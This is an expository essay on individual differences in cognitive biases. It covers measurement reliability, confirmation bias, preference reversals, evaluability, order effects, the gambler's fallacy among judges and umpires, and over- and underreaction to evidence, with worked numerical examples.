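Reliability, expressed as a number, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.4 means that 40% comes from real differences and 60% from noise. The noise on one task has nothing to do with the noise on another, so it doesn't make the two scores rise and fall together. But it does spread each set of scores out, and a correlation compares how much scores move together with how spread out they are. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one:

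r_observed = r_true × √(rel₁ × rel₂)

If the true correlation between two biases is 0.6 and the tasks used to measure them have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.27. A researcher who didn't correct for reliability would think that one bias accounted for 7% of the variation in the other (0.27²), when the real figure is 36% (0.6²).

Testing more people doesn't solve this problem. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* (Ruggeri, Ashcroft-Jones and colleagues, 2023) measured ten biases and found low correlations between them among 3,346 people, except between two measures of overconfidence that depended partly on the other answers. A sample that large gives a precise estimate of the observed correlations. But the study was designed to test whether biases help explain who escapes poverty, and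 it used only 15 either-or choices to measure all ten. With so few questions, the true correlations could be much higher than the observed ones.

Aczel and colleagues' results are open to the same objection. They report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of a total score from how well its parts agree. The two questionnaires in their first study had alphas of 0.37 and 0.23, far below the usual standard of 0.70. An alpha of 0.37 over 13 questions means the average correlation between questions was about 0.04. If each question had a reliability of 0.2, the average correlation between the biases themselves would be about 0.2, and if each had a reliability of 0.1, it would be about 0.4. Alpha can be low because the biases are unrelated or because the questions are noisy, and one question per bias is not enough to tell which.

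The remedy is to use several questions for each bias. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues did this for framing and also replaced the either-or choice with a six-point scale. Their tasks had alphas between 0.54 and 0.77. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* lists measures of 41 biases and finds that reliability is usually above 0.70 where researchers report it, though measures of framing and sunk costs have repeatedly fallen below that. Of 78 studies that used several questions per bias, only 14 reported reliability. Low reliability is also a problem for economists' tests of whether people's choices are consistent with each other. Nitsch (2022) found it in eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people.

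*Individual differences in cognitive biases* (Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov, 2015) reports the best test of the objection. In the study, 243 students took new multi-question tests of seven biases, including anchoring, overconfidence, base rate neglect and the sunk cost effect. All except the test of hindsight bias had reliabilities above 0.70. Tests this reliable should have revealed any strong correlations that noise had been hiding, but the correlations between biases were still below 0.20. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.20 implies a true correlation of 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. That is an upper limit for the six reliable tests, since higher reliabilities or lower observed correlations would make it smaller. Someone whose true level of one bias is one standard deviation above average should therefore be, at most, about 0.29 standard deviations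 above average on another.

All seven biases still appeared on average. Similarly, the four invented judges showed both biases on average, even though their results on essays and proofs were uncorrelated.

The limit of 0.29 depends on which kind of reliability goes into the formula. Alpha measures whether people answer similar questions consistently in one sitting, but their answers may change from week to week. When Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested people twice, scores from the two sessions correlated at around 0.50. If the same were true of Teovanović and colleagues' tasks, the limit would rise to 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. Students also differ less in ability than the general public, which may make correlations smaller. Better measurement could therefore reveal a moderate connection between biases, but is unlikely to reveal a single trait that makes people biased in everything.

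### Confirmation bias

Researchers have measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an idea over evidence against it, in several ways in the same people. In *On a generality of confirmation bias*, Teovanović and Berthet gave 200 people in France nine tasks, one for each combination of three experimental set-ups and three components of the bias.

In the first paradigm, participants see cards marked E, C, 4 and 9 and have to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose the 4, which can only fit the rule, and overlook the 9, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on the back. The second is based on a puzzle about the hidden rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. In the third, participants choose questions to find out whether a person has some trait, such as emotional stability.

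In each paradigm, Teovanović and Berthet measured how people search for evidence, how they weigh evidence they are given, and which evidence they remember. Each score was the difference between a person's responses to confirming and disconfirming information. Overall, people chose confirming options 69% of the time and disconfirming ones 48% of the time, and the bias appeared in seven of the nine tasks.

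If the paradigm mattered most, people's search, weighing and memory scores should agree within each paradigm, such as the card tasks. If the component mattered most, a person who weighed evidence in a biased way in one paradigm should do so in the others. The results fitted the second pattern better. A statistical model with a factor for each component clearly improved on a model with a single general factor, but a model with a factor for each paradigm did not.

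The advantage is narrower in the correlations themselves. They average 0.30 for the same component in different paradigms, 0.26 for different components in the same paradigm, and 0.16 when both differ. Most of the agreement comes from the weighing of evidence:

| Component | Cards and 2-4-6 | Cards and interview | 2-4-6 and interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for evidence | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
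| Weighing evidence | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Remembering evidence | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Without the correlation of 0.66, the average for the same component would fall to 0.26, equal to the average for the same paradigm. Teovanović and Berthet also allowed an extra link between two of the interview tasks in every model they compared. That link is a similarity within one paradigm, so the comparison may understate how much the paradigm matters.

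Unreliable measurement can't explain why bias in weighing evidence carried over so much better than bias in searching for it, though both are called "confirmation bias". For the card and 2-4-6 paradigms, the reliabilities were 0.93 and 0.68 for weighing and 0.84 and 0.75 for searching, so correcting for unreliability increases both correlations by almost the same factor. The correlation between paradigms rises from 0.66 to 0.83 for weighing, but only from 0.16 to 0.20 for searching. People with a larger bias in weighing evidence in one paradigm strongly tended to show a larger one in the other, while the size of a person's bias in searching in one was a poor guide to its size in the other.

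Teovanović and Berthet found no reliable general factor in this experiment and describe confirmation bias as a family of related but fairly independent biases. *A common factor underlying confirmation bias in hypothesis testing tasks*, which appears to analyse the same 200 people, emphasises the agreement between paradigms and infers a common factor "at least to some extent". The two conclusions are compatible if each component of confirmation bias has its own common factor. For example, a factor for weighing evidence could affect several paradigms without making people search for evidence in a biased way.

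Another experiment, reported in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, found some carry-over between two similar tasks, one about pain and one about mental effort. Participants (95 to 99 in each analysis) saw cues that raised or lowered their expectations, then learned more from experiences that fitted the cue than from those that contradicted it. The size of a person's bias was moderately stable across the two tasks. Both tasks measured the bias in the same way, so the similarity could come from a shared learning process, the shared format, or both.

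## Does the way a question is asked change the bias?

Other psychologists have kept the content of a question fixed and changed how people answer it, to separate the effects of a shared format from those of a shared process. In several well-studied cases, changing the format created, removed or reversed a bias.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The classic demonstration comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values, in which one bet was likely to win a little and the other offered a smaller chance of a large prize. This was their first pair:

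| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Risky | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students imagined playing the bets and picked the one they preferred from each of six pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and gave the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the risky one. When they chose the risky bet, they priced the safe one higher only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

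Random slips can't explain this pattern. Suppose people truly prefer the safe bet with probability *p* in both tasks and sometimes answer wrongly by accident. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that *p*(1 − *p*) would have to lie between 0.27 and 0.32 to produce their results, but it can't exceed 0.25. It reaches that maximum when *p* is one half, and the two kinds of reversal would then be equally common. In the first experiment, the two kinds made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses.

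Reversals also occurred with real money and careful instructions. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for cash, and priced the risky bet higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

Such preferences can cost people money. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student had chosen a safe bet over a risky one three times, yet he finally priced the safe bet at 400 points and the risky one at 550. An experimenter could sell him the risky bet for 550, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer, and the experimenter could repeat the trade. They interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for cash. Six changed an answer after a little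 persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this kind of trade, and two refused to change anything.

### Why the response scale matters

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who price a bet start from the prize, which is already in dollars, and then lower the figure too little to allow for the odds and the possible loss. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. More people priced the risky bet higher when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's prize (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of prizes was unrelated to their choices (−0.03). The difference in possible losses strongly predicted choices (0.82) and had no comparable effect on prices.

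Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, offered a more general explanation, that how much weight people give an attribute depends on the kind of response they are asked for. One reason is scale compatibility, which means that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prizes are in dollars, so they count for more when people price a gamble than when they choose between gambles. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, found the same effect outside gambling, when people predicted market values and course grades.

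The first pair of bets shows how a change of weights can reverse a preference. The safe bet's chance of winning is 3 times the risky bet's, and the risky bet's prize is 4 times the safe bet's. If both ratios count equally and the losses are ignored, the risky bet is ahead by 4 to 3. If people give probability one and a half times as much weight when they choose, the 3 becomes 3^1.5, or about 5.2, which is more than 4, so they prefer the safe bet.

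The 1988 account also includes a "prominence effect", in which people give the most important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching, where they adjust one option until it is as good as another. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that judging how strongly one prefers an option works much like choosing, while putting a money value on it works much like matching. Rating scales fell in between. A bias could therefore differ between a rating and a price, even though both are numbers.

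Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) dispute the idea that only the weights change. They compared attractiveness ratings with buying prices and found that the order of preference changed in a way that contingent weighting didn't fit. In their view, a new format changes how people combine the information, for example from adding to multiplying. In Khosrowi's terms, this would be a difference in structure, not just in parameters. A researcher who knows the weights for both formats can use the bias in one to forecast the bias in the other, unless people combine the information differently, in which case she also needs to know the new rule.

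### Seeing options together or one at a time

Lichtenstein and Slovic changed both the task and the presentation, since people chose between bets shown in pairs but priced bets shown one at a time. When *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* separated the two, people who saw gambles one at a time preferred the riskier ones whether they chose or set prices. Some of the original reversal may therefore come from whether people saw the bets together or apart. This difference in presentation is unlikely to explain all reversals, because neither of Mellers and colleagues' response formats requires a comparison.

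Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the response the same and changed only how many options people saw. In one study, 202 students said how much they would pay for a CD changer, a player that holds several discs. Player J held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003%; player S held 20 and had a distortion of 0.01%. Everyone learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Some students saw both players and others saw only one. Half also learned that distortion on most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

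| Information about distortion | Players seen | Price for J (better sound) | Price for S (more discs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No range given | Both | $228 | $204 |
| No range given | One | $212 | $256 |
| Range given | Both | $222 | $186 |
| Range given | One | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, students paid more for J when they saw both players and more for S when they saw only one. With the range, they paid more for J either way. Every answer was a price in dollars, so scale compatibility can't explain the reversal.

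Hsee thinks this happens because some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Most people have a rough idea whether 20 discs is a lot, but few know whether 0.01% distortion is bad. Someone who sees only one player therefore relies on the number of discs, whereas someone who sees both can tell which sounds better. People can also judge the distortion figure better if they are told the range. Hsee checked this by asking students who had seen one player to rate, from 1 to 4, how good an idea they had of what the figure meant. The average rose from 1.98 to 2.53 when they knew the range, while the ratings for disc capacity hardly changed.

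Hsee and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by asking 294 students to rate a college applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on the applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score. Among students who knew nothing about the distribution of scores, the average rating rose only from 5.1 for a score of 1,100 to 5.8 for 1,400. Among students who knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, it rose from 3.0 to 8.3. Without a standard of comparison, people stayed near the middle of the scale, which could look like indifference to the score.

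When people evaluate options separately, they can even value a larger set less than a smaller one. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw the sets side by side. Comparison corrected an error here, but it doesn't always improve judgement. For example, a buyer who compares two CD changers may pay extra for a difference in distortion that she would never hear at home.

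### Judging as you go or at the end

A format can also determine when people give their answers. A juror, for instance, might revise her opinion after each witness or wait until she has heard them all. In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a belief-adjustment model that predicts how this affects the weight of early and late evidence. Its main equation is:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k[s(x_k) − R]

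- *S_k* is the person's belief after *k* pieces of evidence, and *S_(k−1)* is the belief just before the latest piece.
- *s(x_k)* is how strongly the latest piece, *x_k*, seems to count for or against the claim.
- *R* is the reference point for judging that piece. It is zero when people treat evidence simply as positive or negative.
- *w_k* is the weight the person gives to the adjustment.

In the model, the weight given to new evidence depends on the current belief, *S_(k−1)*. According to *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, the model predicts that the same contrary evidence has more impact on a stronger belief. In a simple version, the weight is *S_(k−1)* for contrary evidence and 1 − *S_(k−1)* for supporting evidence.

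Suppose a juror starts with a belief of 0.5 that the defendant is guilty, then hears one piece of evidence for guilt (*s* = 0.5) and one against (*s* = −0.5). If the evidence for guilt comes first, her belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and then falls to 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. In the opposite order, her belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Her final belief leans towards the later evidence in both cases, which is called a recency effect.

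If she answers only at the end, the first piece may set her impression, and she may then adjust too little for the second. If she gives the second piece half its usual weight, she finishes at 0.75 − 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.56, when the evidence for guilt comes first, and at about 0.44 when it comes last. The earlier evidence now has more influence, which is a primacy effect. Hogarth and Einhorn predicted this reversal for short, simple tasks. In complex tasks they expected recency in both formats, because people who have a lot to remember would update as they went along anyway.

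The step-by-step prediction has held up better than the other. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested it with evidence that pointed in different directions. Later evidence had more influence, especially when the pieces differed greatly in strength, and training didn't eliminate the effect. The model also predicts that order should have no effect if all the evidence points the same way, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains. In the simple version, for example, supporting pieces with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 take the juror from 0.5 to 0.8 in either order.

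Evidence on judgements made at the end is mixed. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence from a criminal case. Those who responded after every piece put the probability of guilt at 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. Those who responded after each set of four showed no significant order effect, although the model predicted recency for this group too because a legal case is a complex task. However, this group also gave a judgement halfway through, so the study wasn't a pure test of judging at the end. Earlier legal studies that Qiao and Lagnado review found primacy in some cases and recency in others. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis, suggests that the amount of information and the need to rely on memory affect the result.

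People may also differ from machines in how the order of evidence affects their judgement. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), four language models gave the same evidence more weight when it came first.

### Probabilities or counts

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that some famous biases arise because researchers ask about probabilities when people reason better with counts. In one example, a disease affects 1% of women, and a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without the disease. Many people conclude that a woman who tests positive probably has it. When the problem is restated in counts, or "natural frequencies", 10 of every 1,000 women have the disease and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the 990 who don't have it. So 8 of the 103 women with positive results have the disease, or about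 8%. In 1995, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported that this format raised the share of correct solutions across 15 such problems from 16% to 46%.

Gigerenzer concluded that the mind is adapted to counting events, and that errors with single-event probabilities are weak evidence of how well people reason. Kahneman and Amos Tversky replied in 1996 that they had already found that counts reduce the conjunction fallacy, and that counts don't remove every bias. In one of their examples, some people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and others estimated how many would have "n" as their second-last letter. The typical estimates were about 13 and 5, although every word ending in "ing" has "n" as its second-last letter. People made this error even though both questions asked for counts, because "ing" words come to mind more easily.

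Other psychologists think natural frequencies help because they show how the groups fit together. "80 of every 100 women with the disease" is also a count, but it leaves out how many women have the disease. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that frequencies of this kind didn't help, so counting alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. Gigerenzer's practical point still holds under this explanation, because a bias measured with percentages may be much smaller when people see the groups. The "ing" example suggests that the same change would do little to reduce an error that comes from what people can recall.

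### When new content changes the question

Most people overlook the odd number in the card task about vowels and even numbers. Changing the content can greatly reduce this error. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine checking whether drinkers were obeying the rule "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19". The cards showed a beer, a soft drink, an age of 22 and an age of 16. Nearly three quarters correctly chose the beer and the 16-year-old, although none solved the version with letters and numbers.

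Leda Cosmides argued that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats, those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed a broader explanation, that people learn general rules about permission. They found that many people could solve an abstract version of the problem, in which someone must meet a precondition before taking an action, without any mention of beer or a familiar social setting.

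Another objection is that the two versions are different tasks. In the letter version, people test whether a rule is true, whereas in the drinking version they accept the rule and look for someone breaking it, so an underage drinker is the obvious person to check. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that people choose the cards that seem relevant. They improved performance by making exceptions to the rule more relevant, even when the rule had nothing to do with permission. If they are right, success in the drinking task doesn't show that someone has lost a bias in testing hypotheses.

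### Predicting the effect of a new format

These theories make different predictions about a teacher who gives long essays undeserved credit. Hsee's work suggests that if she doesn't really know how long an essay should be, her length bias will be larger when she compares two essays than when she marks one. Telling her the usual range of lengths could increase the bias in her single marks. Spelling mistakes are easy to notice in one essay, so her reaction to them should depend less on whether she sees another. The belief-adjustment model suggests that a strong ending will count for more if she revises her mark after every page. Scale compatibility predicts that length will matter more if she estimates how many hours the student worked than if she picks the better essay, because extra pages are easy to convert into extra hours.

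The first of these predictions has the best support, because Hsee made the reversal disappear by supplying the missing information. The prediction still depends on knowing which attributes people find hard to evaluate, so a researcher should measure that separately, as Hsee did. Otherwise, she could explain any reversal afterwards by assuming that the attribute that lost influence was the hard one.

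## Does one mechanism produce the same bias in every task?

A single mechanism can bias people's answers upward in one task and downward in another. People in very different jobs can also make the same error while researchers remain unsure what causes it.

### The gambler's fallacy in three professions

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) looked for this fallacy among people doing their normal work. Someone who thinks streaks are rarer than they are will expect a weak case after a strong one. If the next case is hard to judge, that expectation may influence her decision, so that she approves too few cases after an approval and too many after a refusal.

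They tested this prediction in three jobs:

- *Asylum judges*: the data covered 150,357 decisions by 357 judges in US immigration courts. The courts assign cases to judges at random and the judges take them in order of arrival, so a strong case shouldn't make a weak one more likely to follow.
- *Loan officers*: in an experiment in India, bank staff reviewed six real loan applications per session, in random order. The experimenters knew how each loan had turned out.
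- *Baseball umpires*: umpires call a pitch a "strike" if it passes through a defined zone and a "ball" if it misses. A tracking system recorded the path of about 1.5 million pitches, so Chen and colleagues could compare calls on pitches in the same place.

In all three jobs, a "yes" made another "yes" less likely. The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with decisions that followed a "no".

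| Decision | Change in the broad sample | Change where the effect was larger |
|---|---|---|
| Grant asylum | −0.5 | −3.3, for less extreme judges hearing two cases of the same type on one day |
| Approve a loan, with pay that didn't depend on accuracy | −8 | −23, for officers with moderate approval rates |
| Call a strike | −0.9 | More than −3, for consecutive pitches near the edge of the zone |

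The effect was stronger after streaks. In the narrower asylum sample, judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants than after two refusals, a substantial difference given that they granted asylum in 29% of all cases.

The bias was weaker among experienced judges and loan officers, and among officers who spent longer on the application. When pay depended on accuracy, the bias was close to zero for loan officers as a whole, though those with moderate approval rates still showed a change of about 5 points. Among umpires, the bias was ten to fifteen times larger on borderline pitches than on obvious ones.

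Chen and colleagues point out that these differences don't show that anyone had stopped believing in the gambler's fallacy. An experienced judge may expect a weak case after a strong one as much as a new judge does, but rely more on the evidence in front of her. The mistaken belief could therefore carry over to a task where it has almost no visible effect.

One complication in the loan experiment is that most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so after a good loan, the next one really was slightly more likely to be bad. However, the experimenters had told the officers that the loans came at random from a large pool. Officers who had worked out the pattern should also have used it most when they were paid for accuracy, but the effect was weakest then.

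These results are evidence that the bias carries over between tasks on average. Because different people did each job, the results can't show whether a judge who alternates too much in court would also do so as an umpire.

### Contrast and assimilation

Another possible explanation is a contrast effect, in which an ordinary case looks worse because the decision-maker compares it with an excellent one she has just seen. She makes this comparison once she sees the ordinary case, whereas the gambler's fallacy leads her to expect a weaker case beforehand.

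Chen and colleagues tried to separate the gambler's fallacy from a contrast effect by checking whether the quality of the previous case mattered in addition to the decision on it. A contrast effect should be larger after an outstanding case than after one that barely succeeded. They found no reliable sign of this for asylum judges and loan officers, which favours the gambler's fallacy. But they could measure quality only imperfectly, and people who commit the gambler's fallacy might also react more strongly after a case they felt sure about. Umpires were slightly more likely to switch their call after an obvious strike, which fits a contrast effect, so Chen and colleagues couldn't rule one out.

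Whether the bias should appear in a new task depends on what causes it. If people predict the quality of the next application before reading it, the gambler's fallacy should distort their predictions, but a contrast effect can't, because they don't yet have that application to compare with the earlier ones.

In some sequences, judgements move towards the previous one instead, which psychologists call assimilation. Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner examined this possibility in judgements of performance in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison* (2006). *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* reports that earlier research had found assimilation in gymnastics scores, but that diving scores at the 2012 and 2016 Olympics showed contrast, with divers scoring higher after a poor dive and lower after a good one. The study's author described most of the effects as medium-sized in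 an article for Medical Xpress (2017).

One theory explains both results by what judges notice. The second athlete's score moves towards the first's if the two seem similar, and away from it if the judge focuses on their differences. A judge who compares each performance with the previous one could therefore make opposite errors in two sports.

The asylum results don't fit this theory easily. Judges' tendency to reverse the previous decision was about three times as large when both applicants had the same nationality. If shared nationality makes applicants seem similar, the theory predicts that decisions should move closer together. The gambler's fallacy fits better, since a judge may see two applicants from one country as part of the same sequence. Shared nationality may also lead judges to look for differences, so a researcher would need to measure what judges attend to before using the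 theory to predict bias in a new task.

### Pulling answers towards a default

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, studied a mechanism that predicts opposite errors even within a single task. They use "cognitive uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether one's own answer is the best one given what one knows. A person may be unsure what a gamble is worth to her, for example, even when she knows the exact odds. In their model, people who find a problem difficult combine a rough estimate of the right answer with a default, the answer they would give without thinking:

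response = λ × signal + (1 − λ) × default

The signal is the rough estimate, which is right on average, and λ is the weight it gets. More uncertain people have a lower λ. If λ is 0.6 and the default is 50%, the average answer is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74% when the true probability is 90%, and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26% when it is 10%. The same process makes the first answer 16 points too low and the second 16 points too high.

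The average error then depends on which questions a task contains. Suppose three forecasting tasks use only events with true probabilities of 10% and 90%:

| Share of events at 10% | Share of events at 90% | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | +12.8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | −12.8 points |

A researcher who looked only at average errors would find overestimation in one task, no bias in another and underestimation in the third, even though λ and the default were the same in all three. A plot of answers against true probabilities would be a line with a slope of 0.6 in each task.

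Enke and Graeber tested the model in three areas. In their main experiments, 500 people said what sure payment they would value as much as a gamble. Another 500 saw coloured balls drawn from one of two bags and estimated the probability that they came from bag A. Both groups also estimated the chance that an investment in the US stock market would be worth less than some amount after a year. After each answer, participants said how certain they were that the best answer lay close to their own (within 50 cents, for gambles).

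In all three areas, less certain people responded less to differences in probability. When the chance of winning a gamble rose by 10 percentage points, people who reported no uncertainty raised the value they put on it by about 7.3% of the prize, while those who reported 50% uncertainty raised it by about 4% of the prize. In the task with bags, the corresponding increases in people's answers were 7.1 and about 5 points. Stock market forecasts followed the same pattern when Enke and Graeber compared them with historical frequencies.

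These are correlations, so Enke and Graeber also made some problems harder without changing the right answer. For instance, participants might see a 10% chance of winning $20 written as "(7×6/2 − 11)%". Reported uncertainty rose by 45% for gambles and 48% for bags, and answers moved closer to the middle in both tasks. This is stronger evidence that difficulty causes the pull towards a default.

However, people who were uncertain in one area weren't reliably uncertain in another. When participants repeated the same problem, their two uncertainty ratings correlated at about 0.7. Uncertainty about the stock market correlated at only 0.19 with uncertainty about gambles and 0.35 with uncertainty about bags. Part of the drop may be noise, because each person made just one stock market forecast. Still, these results fit the low correlations between biases that other studies have found.

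The default also differed between tasks. Enke and Graeber estimated it at 52% for bags and 43% of the prize for gambles. Suppose the right answer in both tasks is 47% and λ is 0.6. The average answer would be 0.6 × 47 + 0.4 × 52 = 49% for bags, which is too high, and 0.6 × 47 + 0.4 × 43 = 45.4% for gambles, which is too low. Enke and Graeber have no general theory of what sets the default, and their attempt to lower it by increasing the number of possible outcomes from two to ten had mixed results. Without an estimate of the default, the model can't predict the direction of an error near the middle of the scale.

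### Weak and strong evidence

People underreact to new information in most laboratory tasks, while prices in financial markets often seem to overreact. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that one mechanism can explain both. People often know which way news should move their beliefs but not how far. If they treat all news as moderately informative, they will overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

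The first test had 500 participants and two decks of cards. The green deck had more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had the reverse. Participants saw one card from a deck chosen at random and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. If spades make up 80% of the green deck and 20% of the purple one, a spade means an 80% chance that the deck is green. If the shares are 55% and 45%, the chance is 55%. Someone who answered 65% in both cases would underreact in the first and overreact in the second.

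People underreacted when the correct answer was above about 67% and overreacted when it was below 60%, with no consistent error in between. They treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was, so they would answer about 52% when the correct answer was 51%. A review of earlier experiments had concluded that underreaction was by far the more common error. Researchers had repeated that finding many times, but none of the comparable studies in the review had used an individual draw weaker than 60%, which is where people overreacted.

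The same reversal appeared in other settings:

- *Basketball forecasts*: 500 fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game progressed. A basket says little about the result early on and much more near the end. Fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth.
- *Sports betting*: Augenblick and colleagues analysed over 5 million transactions on about 260,000 sporting events. Prices generally moved too much early in an event and too little towards the end.
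- *Stock options*: beliefs implied by option prices moved too much when the options had months left. In the last two weeks, they moved too little or about the right amount.

No one knows the correct probability at each moment in the two markets, so Augenblick and colleagues used a different test. Someone who updates correctly changes her mind only when she learns something, so on average the movement in her beliefs must equal the fall in her uncertainty. They measured movement by squaring each change in belief and adding up the squares. Movement that exceeds the fall in uncertainty indicates overreaction, and less movement indicates underreaction. This test depends on using time as a stand-in for the strength of news, which the researchers could control directly in the card experiment.

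This account resembles Enke and Graeber's, but the two can predict opposite errors. Suppose the correct answer is 55% and λ is 0.6. If people pull their answer towards 50%, they will say 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 50 = 53%, which is an underreaction. If they instead pull the strength of the evidence towards that of a typical draw, which would justify 65%, they will say roughly 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 65 = 59%, which is an overreaction. The weakest single draw in Enke and Graeber's main experiment was 65%, so the experiment didn't test the range where the two accounts differ most. Augenblick and colleagues found overreaction in that range, which favours a pull on the strength of evidence, at least for simple card draws.

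Their account is also limited because it assumes that people notice the news, understand its direction, can roughly estimate its strength and know that their estimate is imperfect. If the direction is unclear, people will probably stay close to their earlier belief and underreact even to weak news. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) propose a different model, based on limited attention and imprecise thinking, in which the complexity of the situation also matters and leads to overreaction.

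*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* adds that the strength of evidence can depend on several features, and that neglecting more than one of them can break the usual pattern. Even neglecting one feature can have surprising results when another makes the evidence strong. Suppose someone draws ten spades in a row, replacing the card each time, from one of the 55% and 45% decks. The correct probability that the deck is green is about 88%. A person who counts the spades properly but treats the decks as 60% and 40% will say 98%, overreacting to strong evidence because she misjudged how little the decks differ.

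### The dispute over errors without risk

Economists usually explain odd choices between gambles by people's attitudes to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether people make the same choices when there is no risk. He compared gambles with "mirrors", which pay a guaranteed amount that is described in an equally complicated way. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is 10% of $25 for sure, or $2.50.

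People typically overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones. They also tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Oprea found both patterns in mirrors, often as strongly as in gambles, and people who showed them in one tended to show them in the other. This would be evidence of both average and ranking carry-over, and would suggest that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated options.

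Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on Oprea's paper, argue that the experiment confused its participants. Three quarters of them made mistakes on questions testing whether they understood the instructions. These participants also chose a plainly worse option 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. According to the revised comment, participants who probably did understand the instructions valued mirrors correctly and still showed the usual patterns with gambles.

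Confusion could produce these results because the answers have a lower and an upper limit. Suppose 60% of people correctly value the mirror at $2.50, which is 10% of $25, and the rest pick a number between $0 and $25 at random. The random answers average $12.50, so the overall average is 0.6 × 2.50 + 0.4 × 12.50 = $6.50, or 26% of $25. If the mirror were worth 90% of $25, the average would be $18.50, or 74%. These are the same percentages as in the example of λ and a default, although here nobody adjusts an estimate towards a default. If mirrors and gambles confuse the same people, their errors in the two tasks will also be correlated.

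In this example, the median answer is still correct, because only 4% of people answer below $2.50 and 36% above it. That is why the two sides argued about medians. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, reports Oprea's objection that the medians in the comment were unstable and represented people's behaviour poorly. In *Reply to Data Colada [125]*, Oprea argues that removing people who made mistakes on the instructions changes behaviour much less than the medians suggest, and that errors on mirrors still lean strongly in the usual direction. Such a lean alone does not rule out confusion, because random answers in the example are nine times as likely to be too high as too low.

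Oprea also says in *Reply to Data Colada [124]* that his critics overstate his claim. He denies that his paper rejects prospect theory, the standard description of how people choose between gambles, and notes that economists have long been unsure what exactly the theory describes. On this reading, the theory could accurately describe people's choices even if attitudes to risk only partly explain them.

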